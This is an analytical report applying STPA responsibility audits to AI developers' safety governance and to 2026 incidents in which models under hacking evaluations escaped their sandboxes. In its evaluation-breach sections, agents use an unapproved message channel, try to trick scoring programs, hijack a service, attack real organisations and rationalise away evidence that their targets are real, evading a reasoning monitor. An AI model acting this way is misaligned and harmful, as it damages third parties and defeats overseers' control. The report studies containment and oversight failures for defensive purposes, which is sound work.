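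They made an exception for practices so common in the industry that nobody would conclude a developer lacked them just because its framework didn't mention them. They assumed the developer followed these practices, but still asked who configured each one and who audited it.

The second pass compared the requirements with evidence of what happens in practice, including research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. Each requirement received one of three verdicts:

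- **Evidenced:** the evidence supports the view that the company meets the requirement.
- **Violated:** the evidence indicates that it does not.
- **Unknown:** there is too little evidence to judge.

These verdicts did not change the first-pass model. Each "unknown" became a disclosure requirement, something the company would have to reveal before an outsider could judge it.

For example, SB 53 requires a developer to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, so in the first pass the analyst records reporting as a control action. If no source says who makes the report, the analyst marks the controller as absent and derives a requirement, for example that someone must be responsible for deciding whether an event is reportable and must hear of it in time. If, in the second pass, the analyst found a former employee's account of a report that was never sent because two teams each expected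 the other to send it, that would count as a violation. With no evidence either way, the analyst would record the verdict as "unknown" and ask the company to disclose who is responsible.

Carlucci and colleagues do not say how many requirements received each verdict, so readers can't tell whether the second pass found many violations or mostly requirements that outsiders could not check. They used a language model to help parse the concept document and check their findings against the sources, and reviewed its output themselves.

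### Four jobs without a named holder

The finished model has fifteen controllers. Five are AI systems, such as one that reviews code, and four are infrastructure, such as the system that controls access to sensitive files. The other six are people or groups: code reviewers, staff who approve the agent's commands, a small audit team, an incident-response function, the executive safety officer, and any employee who reports a concern. The fifteen controllers carry out 17 of the model's 21 control relationships, and the other four relationships have no named controller.

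| Control action | What it involves | Origin of the duty | Missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the access policy | Decide which sensitive internal resources the model may use, and keep the policy up to date as its access grows | Company documents | Who does it, and what feedback they receive |
| Assess catastrophic risk | Assess and manage the risk from the company's own use of its models, and produce quarterly summaries | SB 53 | Who does it, and what feedback they receive |
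| Pause or restrict use | Pause, restrict or reroute use of a model if confidence in it drops, for example by falling back on a weaker trusted model or a process that people run | Company documents | Who does it, and what feedback they receive |
| Report incidents | Notify the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent | SB 53 | Who does it, and how much detail about the incident reaches them |

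The first pass produced about 50 findings. Many of those about day-to-day enforcement concern whether a control the documents describe is strong enough. The documents contain much less about who sets policy and how the controllers coordinate.

Carlucci and colleagues think the absence of any owner for the four jobs in the public record is a finding in itself, especially for duties in SB 53, since outsiders should be able to check whether a company complies with the law. They do not claim that nobody does these jobs, because a company may have an owner for each and never have mentioned it.

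A gap in a published framework is therefore weaker evidence of a missing responsibility than a gap in the NASA audit, where the MIT group could read the plan itself. If an AI company has already made someone responsible for incident reporting but hasn't said so, it can close the gap by publishing the name of the post. If nobody is responsible, it has to appoint someone and give that person the authority and information to do the job. An auditor working only from public documents can't tell which the company needs to do.

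Some controllers in the control structure are named but have no stated source of information. The executive safety officer decides how far to scale up AI models and where to deploy them, and may allow temporary internal use before an audit is finished. The analysis marks the feedback for both decisions as absent, so the officer could be as poorly informed as the facilities manager in the university laboratory. Employees have a channel for reporting worrying behaviour by an AI model, but the analysis found none for telling them what happened next.

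### Controls without a policy owner

The missing access-policy owner is one of four similar gaps. Carlucci and colleagues found four controls that the documents describe well: access control, a list of commands the agent may run without asking, automated tests for security-relevant code changes, and sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted computing environment. Each control enforces a policy, but the researchers could not find out who writes any of these policies.

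A control of this kind is only as strict as its policy. Suppose an engineer asks for the agent to have access to one more database because a task is taking too long without it, and somebody approves the request because it is reasonable. After forty such approvals, the agent can reach most of the company's data, even though nobody decided that it should and the access system still blocks everything the policy forbids.

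According to the paper, staff who review code changes look at each one separately, so they are unlikely to notice how far a policy has moved overall. The shuttle's waivers built up in much the same way. An owner of the access policy would need a regular list of the exceptions in force, with their ages, and the authority to cancel them.

Another part of the study used a method called FRAM to examine how ordinary work can erode safeguards. This analysis had to assume that somebody sets the policies, and it assigned the job jointly to the safety team, the company's leadership, and the platform and security staff. That arrangement may well be realistic, but an auditor who found it in a real company would record an overlap until the three groups could explain how they divided the work.

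Access policy appears both here and among the four jobs without a named holder. Some of the "about 50" findings therefore cover the same problems from different angles, much as the MIT group's 250 risks did.

### Who can widen a deployment and who can narrow it

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents name someone who can expand the use of a model, by authorising temporary internal deployment before a full audit is complete, but nobody with the authority to reduce it.

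The paper's own model suggests that the asymmetry is narrower than this. In another row, the same safety officer makes scaling decisions, which include restricting what an AI model may do and where the company deploys it. The officer can therefore refuse when a decision comes up, but the record includes no one who can withdraw an AI model already in use when new evidence makes it look less safe.

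Suppose the officer lets engineers use a new model on Monday, before the audit is complete, because a project depends on it. On Thursday the auditors find something worrying. By then several teams rely on the model, and no scaling decision is due. If only the officer can withdraw the model, the officer must reverse their own decision. The FDA's Office of New Drugs faced a similar difficulty over recalls. If anyone in the safety team can withdraw it, the whole team needs to know this, and the engineers need to know they must comply.

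(It is also not entirely clear who holds the power to expand. The model assigns it to the safety officer, but the concept document the authors wrote gives it to an "executive-level safety team".)

Naming someone would not ensure that a pause came in time. In the part of the study that uses STPA, both the engineer using an agent and the company's safety oversight staff can stop it. The authors had a language model generate about 250 scenarios for how this and other control actions could go wrong, and then grouped them into a few dozen types. Several of these concern the organisation more than the technology:

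- Each controller assumes that another is dealing with the problem.
- The controller sees the need to act, but the approval procedure takes too long.
- The controller knows the safe course but would pay a personal or organisational price for taking it.
- An earlier false alarm has damaged trust, so people are less willing to give or obey the next order.

The technician in the university laboratory faced the last of these. A company that wants a usable power to pause would have to decide in advance what happens to someone who uses it mistakenly.

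### What the companies' own documents add

The gap in risk assessment looks smaller for Anthropic than the generic model suggests. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must approve the report too.

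This also provides some of the feedback that Carlucci and colleagues marked as absent, since the officer receives the report along with criticisms of it from other staff. Carlucci and colleagues used version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, and Anthropic's record of later changes does not mention adding these decision-makers. They may have overlooked the procedure, or judged that it did not cover the whole task, because their row combines risk assessment with the quarterly summaries that California requires.

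At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer make the decision together, but Anthropic does not say in the policy what happens if they disagree. If both must approve, either can block a risky deployment. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, the person responsible for the company's revenue has the final say on its safety. The Columbia investigators objected to a similar combination of responsibilities in the shuttle programme manager's job.

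The officer also approves deployments, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports that someone has broken it. Unlike NASA's plan, Anthropic's procedure lets staff take a report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and a report about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member. But the procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the officer followed the policy but made a bad decision would need another way to object.

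OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The group's position resembles that of the FDA's drug safety office. OpenAI's main document on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is in its second version, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another.

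OpenAI's newer procedures, described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), require a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board. An auditor would want to know who decides whether a determination goes to the group. If the team that wants to advance the model decides, the group can check only the cases that team sends it.

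Carlucci and colleagues found that none of their sources specifies who should carry out the four actions. Those sources include version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework.

#### Incident reports and quarterly summaries

The study's findings on the two legal duties are less certain than those on access and pausing, because the study does not list the documents the companies wrote specifically to comply with the law. Anthropic states in its scaling policy that it addresses SB 53's requirements separately. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose, which describes how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

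OpenAI (2026) followed in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has a chapter on allocating responsibility for risk management and a section on reporting critical incidents to outside bodies.

These are the natural places for a company to say who sends the quarterly summaries and who notifies the regulator, so anyone repeating the study should start with them. A chapter on responsibility can still leave parts of a duty unassigned. The auditor has to check each part of each duty, as with the verbs in NASA's requirement on standards: who recognises an incident, who decides that it is reportable, who sends the report, and who steps in if the person responsible is away when the 24-hour limit applies.

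#### The power to pause

Events since the study support its caveat that a power may exist even if the frameworks don't name it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research systems. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Someone at each company evidently had the authority to stop work on a valuable model.

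A pause that senior managers order after weeks of discussion is weak evidence that anyone has standing authority to order one. OpenAI's measures in August followed security breaches during its own tests of AI agents. An auditor would want to know whether someone could have ordered the same pause a month earlier, based only on a warning.

OpenAI has since built a quicker way to stop smaller pieces of work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a central system that can halt a model's output in any research job within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction, which can come from automated monitors. Every research job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to proceed. Stopping a model in an individual research job therefore has a named executor, although it is a machine. Raj does not say who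 approves the safety cases, or who decides to halt a whole training programme when dozens of jobs each look acceptable.

Anthropic has changed its commitments on pausing more than its procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, clearly ahead of every competitor, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

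Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In STPA terms, a pause can also be an unsafe control action, much as refusing a good drug can harm patients. Critics could reply that any developer can use this argument to justify carrying on, and that a company is a poor judge of whether its presence at the frontier makes others safer.

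The pause now depends on a judgement about competitors. Somebody has to decide whether Anthropic has a significant lead, and whether it still has one three months into a delay. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would presumably decide, since they approve development plans, but in the commitments Anthropic says only that "we" will delay.

#### Access to internal systems

The access policy remains the clearest gap at Anthropic. The company makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for implementing its whole safety framework, but the framework assigns nobody to decide which internal systems a model may reach, or to review those permissions as they accumulate. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the framework's main procedures. That review can't find this gap, because a company can follow every procedure it has written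 and still have left a job out. To find it, the reviewer would have to start from a list of safety requirements, as the MIT group did at NASA.

### Whether the law requires a named person

SB 53 assigns its duties to the developer as a company. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, developers must explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no standard for these disclosures. Any frontier developer must report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Large developers must describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their own procedures, but they can choose which roles to assign.

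There is a reasonable case for this, since the state can hold the company liable whoever inside it was at fault, and a law that prescribed particular posts would suit some companies badly and might soon be out of date. But liability takes effect only after a report has failed to arrive. A regulator who wants to prevent that needs to know beforehand that somebody is responsible for sending it.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to what an STPA auditor would ask for. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. One of its commitments concerns the allocation of responsibility for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to define who oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance about it. Ownership includes managing the response to serious incidents.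 Signatories must also give these people adequate resources. The commitment is directly relevant to risk assessment and incident reporting. OpenAI's chapter on allocation has almost the same title as the commitment.

The commitment is in the code's chapter on safety and security, whereas Carlucci and colleagues cite the chapter on transparency. Citing the commitment would have strengthened their argument, because a signatory that has kept it should be able to name an owner for each of these jobs. The commitment might not have changed what the public can see, because signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

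Carlucci and colleagues think that a detailed enough description of a company's controls could in principle answer most of their questions about who is responsible for what. For more sensitive information, such as how many exceptions to its access rules a company has granted, they recommend publishing aggregated or redacted figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. The name of the post responsible for incident reports does not seem sensitive enough to need such protection.

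US federal law may build on state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If Congress copied SB 53's approach, the duty to report would apply nationwide, but each company would still decide who reports.

The heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee could take on some of the unassigned responsibilities, particularly the power to order a pause, but it meets too rarely to make day-to-day decisions about what an agent may access. The external auditor could ask each company who holds the four jobs.

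In December, InfoCom reported a further proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass one of those limits. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play, so the proposal would give the whole industry a new safety requirement that nobody is yet responsible for enforcing.

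## AI evaluation breaches in 2026: a worked audit of responsibilities

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers found that models under test had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. The developers' accounts of what went wrong include more detail about who did what than their safety frameworks do, so it is possible to try a responsibility audit on real events.

Nobody appears to have published a STAMP or STPA analysis of these breaches. Mylius and Barrett et al. wrote about STPA and AI in 2025, before the breaches came to light, and later work takes other approaches. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) simulates how capable agents and weak controls combine to make such incidents more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology rates three of the incidents at level 2 on its scale for loss of control in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).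 The audit below is an illustration based on public reports, most of them from the companies it examines.

### The breaches

All the breaches happened during tests of how well AI models can hack. For these tests, developers switch off some safeguards to find out the most a model could do, so safety depends on keeping the model away from real targets.

The largest breach came from OpenAI's testing and affected Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), models that were meant to be isolated while working on security exercises reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), who helped to investigate, wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments took part in a message exchange that OpenAI had not approved.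 Accounts of the agents' purpose differ. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that an agent was looking for the answers to the exercises. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that agents mostly joined the exchange out of curiosity about the scoring program, which they hoped to trick.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Anthropic's model, Claude, broke into real organisations. In the most serious, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding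 with Irregular. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

Other developers also had incidents in Irregular's tests. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website, and OpenAI (2026) reported this the following week. Meta disclosed a similar case, which an Irregular spokesperson traced to the same problem as Anthropic's, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. The Record noted that Irregular has not given the total number of incidents.

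The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of breach. It deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and told them which simulated networks to attack. It found 19 events in which models went beyond that scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

### Four requirements and five parties

The loss to prevent is harm to an organisation that never agreed to take part in a test. The hazard is that a model under test can act on live systems outside the test. Inverting the hazard, and adding what has to happen if it arises anyway, gives four safety requirements:

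1. A test must have no route to live systems.
2. Somebody must verify the configuration before each run.
3. Somebody must watch each run and be able to stop it.
4. Affected organisations must hear about a breach in time to protect themselves.

Some testers would find requirement 1 too strict. AISI's test broke it by design, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. An auditor would raise this objection with the people who agreed the requirements, who might allow a route if a named person has approved it and somebody can halt the run at once.

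Carlucci and colleagues modelled a composite developer, but the table below covers only the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic, as they were before Anthropic's review in July. "Overlapping" means that two parties were both involved in the work and the accounts do not clearly divide it between them. "Unassigned" means that the accounts suggest the party did not have the job, and "unknown" means that they do not establish whether it did. The company named in each cell is the source.

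| Safety requirement | Developer's evaluation team | Developer's security team | Outside evaluator | Executives | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No route to live systems | Overlapping: Anthropic (July) reports a misunderstanding with Irregular | Unknown: Anthropic (August) says its earlier security work missed outside tests | Overlapping: Irregular says the environment had internet access unintentionally | Unknown: Anthropic (July) | Unassigned: Anthropic (July) describes an arrangement between two companies |
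| 2. Configuration verified before each run | Unassigned: Anthropic (August) says it needed to establish a process for this | Unknown: Anthropic (August) | Assigned in part: Irregular checked invented names, but not before every run | Unknown: Anthropic (August) | Unassigned: Anthropic (July) |
| 3. Somebody watches and can stop the run | Overlapping: Anthropic (July) says both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly | Unknown: Anthropic (August) | Overlapping: Anthropic (July) | Unknown: Anthropic (July) does not say who ordered the halt on 23 July | Unassigned: Anthropic (July) |
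| 4. Affected organisations told in time | Overlapping: Anthropic (July) says it notified them | Unknown: Anthropic (July) | Overlapping: Irregular says it made sure they were notified | Unknown: Anthropic (July) | Unknown: Anthropic (July) does not mention telling any authority |

The auditor has to read across the whole row to find a gap, because a requirement does not need five owners and can be covered even if some cells are unassigned. Requirement 2 comes closest to a gap, since Irregular checked only part of the configuration and Anthropic seems to have had no process for checking any of it. Somebody may have had the duty on paper and neglected it, which would look the same from outside. The overlap on requirement 4 did no visible harm, because at least one company told each organisation, but each company could have waited for the other to do it.

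The column for Anthropic's evaluation team is partly guesswork. Anthropic writes "we" throughout, so the column is based on the assumption that the people who run the tests also did the related work.

### Following the overlap through

Two companies shared responsibility for keeping the test sealed. Irregular could open or close the environment's connection to the internet. Anthropic wrote the prompt that told Claude what the environment was like, and could decline to use the environment. These control actions could be unsafe in each of the four ways:

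1. Neither company checks for routes out of the environment before a run.
2. Anthropic goes ahead with a run in an open environment, using a prompt that says it is closed.
3. Irregular checks an invented company name when it writes the test, but not before a later run, by which time somebody may have registered a website under that name.
4. The companies let a run continue after the model has left the test.

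At least three of these happened. The third closely resembles what happened, since Irregular's original check missed a little-known website that already existed. There was plenty of time for the fourth to cause harm, because the runs in Anthropic's four cases each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The immediate cause was that both companies wrongly believed the environment was closed. The accounts don't explain how they came to believe this. Each may have thought that the other had checked, as the groups testing the Milstar software did, or nobody may have thought to check. Dividing the work between the companies would solve the first problem, but the second requires adding a task that neither had considered.

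Irregular's account suggests several other causes. Developers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a round of testing involves thousands of simulations with varying settings. Some tests have internet access for good reason, so an open connection would not necessarily look wrong to an engineer in a hurry. Feedback was also poor, because a hacking test is full of behaviour that security software flags as an attack, and the real attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

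The model is also a controller, and its prompt gave it a false picture of its surroundings. In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on that false picture and called the breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It partly withdrew this in September because Claude had seen considerable evidence that the internet was real and had tended to explain it away. Anthropic's researchers also re-ran one model, Mythos 5, from points in the original record, giving it clearer evidence that its targets were real. It kept attacking until they made the evidence unambiguous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. That explains how the models got the opportunity, but dividing the work better between the companies would not correct the models' reasoning.

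### A proposed division of the work

The auditor could divide the work by what each company controls. Irregular would be responsible for sealing the environment, because it can change the settings. Anthropic would be responsible for verifying the seal, and could not start a run without a dated record of a network test on that exact configuration. Any change to the settings would invalidate the record. Anthropic's staff would also use the record to write the prompt, so that the model received an accurate description of its environment.

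This borrows from SUBSAFE, where a missing test record stops a submarine's certification. Either company could stop a run without asking the other. The company that found a breach would have to tell the affected organisation by an agreed deadline and confirm to the other company that it had done so.

Irregular could do the verification as well, since it knows its environments best and one good check could protect all the developers it serves. But the engineers who chose the settings would then be checking their own work, and they had already missed the open connection. If Anthropic did the check instead, its staff would also be tempted to hurry, because Anthropic needs the results before it can release a model. The person who signs the record should therefore not be responsible for the release date, and the timetable has to allow time for a failed check.

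### What Anthropic and Irregular changed

Anthropic paused outside evaluators' hacking tests of unreleased models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic said the tests had resumed under practices it had asked all such evaluators to adopt. Tests have no internet access by default. Prompts must state what is in and out of scope and phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. Evaluators must monitor each run continuously, and the monitor must alert a person and end the run if the model goes out of scope.

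This makes the evaluator responsible for requirement 3. For requirement 2, Anthropic says the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but not who should verify it. It presumably means evaluators, since it addresses the practices to them, in which case the company that sets up the environment also checks it. The published practices do not cover notifying affected organisations.

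Irregular's plan comes closer to the division proposed above. The company intends to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree them with its customers, which would deal directly with the misunderstanding. It also wants a more systematic review before each run, including a new check of invented names. Both measures were still plans when Irregular published its account.

Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the old breaches. Those that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. An evaluator relying on that monitor would have received false feedback from the system it was supposed to control.

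### OpenAI and the alert of 27 June

No outside evaluator was involved in the Hugging Face breach, and people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before it. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the unapproved message channel and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the breach. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

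A second alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders shut the service down and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message channel or understand its significance. Agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

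An auditor would mark responsibility for monitoring the test as assigned at OpenAI, and authority to stop it as unknown. OpenAI does not say whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves or could only advise, or who decided to resume testing. The unsafe control action was that nobody stopped the run after agents had crossed a boundary. One cause was that information from the responders did not reach their leaders. Another may have been that hacking looks normal in a hacking test, though OpenAI has not explained the advice. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argued that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test and should have reassessed the model whenever it gained new abilities (Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*).

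OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams receive a page and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

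The rule still gives one duty to three teams. Sharing the power to stop a test is sensible if anyone may use it alone, and OpenAI says that responders who receive a page can end the experiment. But when three teams share the duty to act, each could wait for the others to finish investigating. OpenAI is working on tools that would stop a test automatically if nobody responded. It has also promised to specify which teams must respond to such incidents and to clarify who decides whether to pause, notify affected parties and restart. Clarifying who decides on restarts would have covered the decision to resume on 7 July.

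OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. A different decision about what to do with that alert would have helped more than either quicker detection or the quicker shutdown tools that OpenAI is developing.

### How late the warnings were

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own models might be responsible and told Hugging Face the same day.

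Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, though it had not yet reached one of them when it published its account. The earliest of the three dated from April. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The fourth case went unnoticed from January until August.

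Both companies gave notice within days of finding out, and nearly all the delay came before they found out. Better monitoring would therefore do more for requirement 4 than a faster procedure for sending warnings. AISI, by contrast, detected unusual activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later. It may have needed that time to work out which models had done what. Nobody can say whether six days was "in time" without an agreed deadline, and California's 15-day limit does not supply one because it covers reports to the state, not warnings to victims. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees stop conditions and notification with outside testers.

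### What only an insider could fill in

Most of the unknown cells concern people inside Anthropic. An insider could say which team accepted Irregular's environments, whether security staff had any part in outside tests, what executives knew, and who had the authority to order the halt on 23 July. The contract and messages between Anthropic and Irregular would show whether they had agreed on who would check the internet connection. At OpenAI, the important missing facts are what authority the on-call staff had on 27 June and what the person who approved the 7 July restart had been told.

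The outside investigation at OpenAI studied how the models behaved and was not designed to answer these questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the alert in June and the response in early July.

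METR has since called for independent investigations that have much deeper access and examine whether a developer's planned remedies address the root causes (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Its agreement with Anthropic is more promising for an audit of responsibilities because it runs for eight weeks at first, covers records from outside the period of the breaches, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. But Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention access to Irregular's staff, and an investigator who could question only Anthropic would hear only one side of the misunderstanding.

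## What the cases share, and how far the method can be trusted

Analysts have applied methods built on STAMP to NASA, US drug regulation and AI developers. The table below compares these audits with the illustrative audit of Anthropic's tests at Irregular and a further case, the US Army's Future Combat Systems. It leaves out SUBSAFE, which Leveson described as an example to learn from but did not audit.

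| Case | Before or after a loss | Sources | Gaps | Overlaps | Redesign proposed | Redesign adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Independent Technical Authority, 2005 | After Columbia, but early in the authority's life | Implementation plan and the analysts' knowledge of NASA | No appeals channel; nobody to make sure staff learned to use hazard analyses | Standards and compliance checks, shared with the safety offices | A standing process for correcting the authority between reviews | Unclear, as NASA replaced the structure within about two years |
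| Vioxx and drug regulation, 2010 | After | Testimony and government audits, with experts reviewing the models | None obvious, though nobody had settled how much evidence a recall needs | Monitoring of adverse events | An independent safety office, and independent information for doctors | Congress had already acted in 2007; the safety office later gained influence |
| Generic AI developer, 2026 | Before a loss of control | Public documents | Four jobs with no publicly named holder | None confirmed | Disclosure of who does what, with sensitive data going to a designated auditor | Too early to tell |
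| Anthropic's tests at Irregular, 2026 | After | The companies' public accounts | Checking the whole configuration before each run | Sealing the environment, watching runs, warning victims | Irregular seals the environment and Anthropic verifies it | Partly, and not because of the audit: Anthropic wants a check before every run but has not said who does it |
| Future Combat Systems, 2026 | After | Published studies, mainly one from RAND | No specific duty without an owner | Unclear roles among the Army, its lead contractors and their subcontractors | Fixed reporting routes and deadlines for critical problems | Impossible, as the programme had ended |

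### The Army's Future Combat Systems

The US Army conceived Future Combat Systems in 1999 and made it an official acquisition programme in 2003. The Army planned 18 weapons and support systems linked by a network. Boeing and SAIC had to combine the work of more than 500 contractors. The expected cost rose from $92 billion to over $200 billion, and the software grew from an estimated 33.7 million lines of code to 114 million. The Defense Department ended the programme in 2009.

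The programme failed without an accident, but STPA can treat such a failure as a loss. Blissett and Paglioni (2026), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Organizational Management*, listed five losses, including the programme's cancellation and the loss of senior officials' trust. They set eight requirements for avoiding these losses, such as clear roles, realistic cost estimates and communication up and down the hierarchy. They then drew the control structure from Congress down to the subcontractors and soldiers and looked for weak channels in it.

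One of these channels ran from the Army's test and evaluation command to the programme manager. It existed formally, but the information often arrived late and filtered, which an organisation chart would not have shown.

The analysis is weak evidence for the method. Blissett and Paglioni took most of the eight requirements from a RAND study of why the programme failed, so their finding that the programme violated them is unsurprising. One requirement, for an effective control system to enforce the programme's constraints, restates a requirement that STAMP applies to any organisation. They based their picture of a well-run programme on the management principles of two companies, Koch Industries and INFICON, and on reforms in the US Navy, without showing that any of these would have suited the Army.

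They argue that an early STPA analysis could have predicted the reporting problems. They also think the method could help with current Army programmes, including the XM30, a planned replacement for the Bradley fighting vehicle. An analyst could easily test that claim by publishing a dated list of the XM30's gaps and weak channels now, which anyone could check in five years.

### What recurs and what differs

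Missing or distorted feedback appears in all five cases and is more common than a duty with no owner. NASA's chief engineer had no independent way to learn that a warrant holder was too lenient. The FDA depended on doctors and patients who happened to report harm. An auditor who looked only for unassigned duties would have found little wrong with drug regulation or Future Combat Systems.

Conflicts between safety and other goals also recur, and assigning someone responsibility for safety doesn't help much when that person has a good reason to overlook problems. Before Columbia, the shuttle programme manager was responsible for both safety and the launch schedule, and the FDA office that had approved a drug also decided whether to recall it. In the Army's case, Blissett and Paglioni report that making progress came to matter more than reporting it honestly.

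A gap means different things in different cases, so the table doesn't show that drug regulation was better organised than NASA. The four AI jobs may have holders whom the companies have never named. Couturier might have recorded a gap if he had listed deciding how much evidence a recall needs as a separate requirement.

None of the cases gives clear evidence that an audit led an organisation to change its structure. NASA reorganised after meeting resistance, Congress legislated before Couturier wrote, and the AI studies are too recent to show an effect. An audit can be accurate even if nobody acts on it, but a manager deciding whether to pay for one would want to know that this evidence is missing.

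### Whether analysts agree

An audit is of limited use if its findings depend mostly on who carried it out. Researchers can test a method's reliability by checking whether an analyst who repeats the work gets the same result, and whether different analysts get the same result. They can test its validity by comparing the result with a trusted standard, such as an analysis by experts.

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) evaluated STPA and two other methods for predicting risks. Participants used the methods on two occasions, and the researchers compared their results between occasions and against a reference analysis. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The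 reliability test compared analysts with themselves, so it does not show whether two people using STPA would agree.

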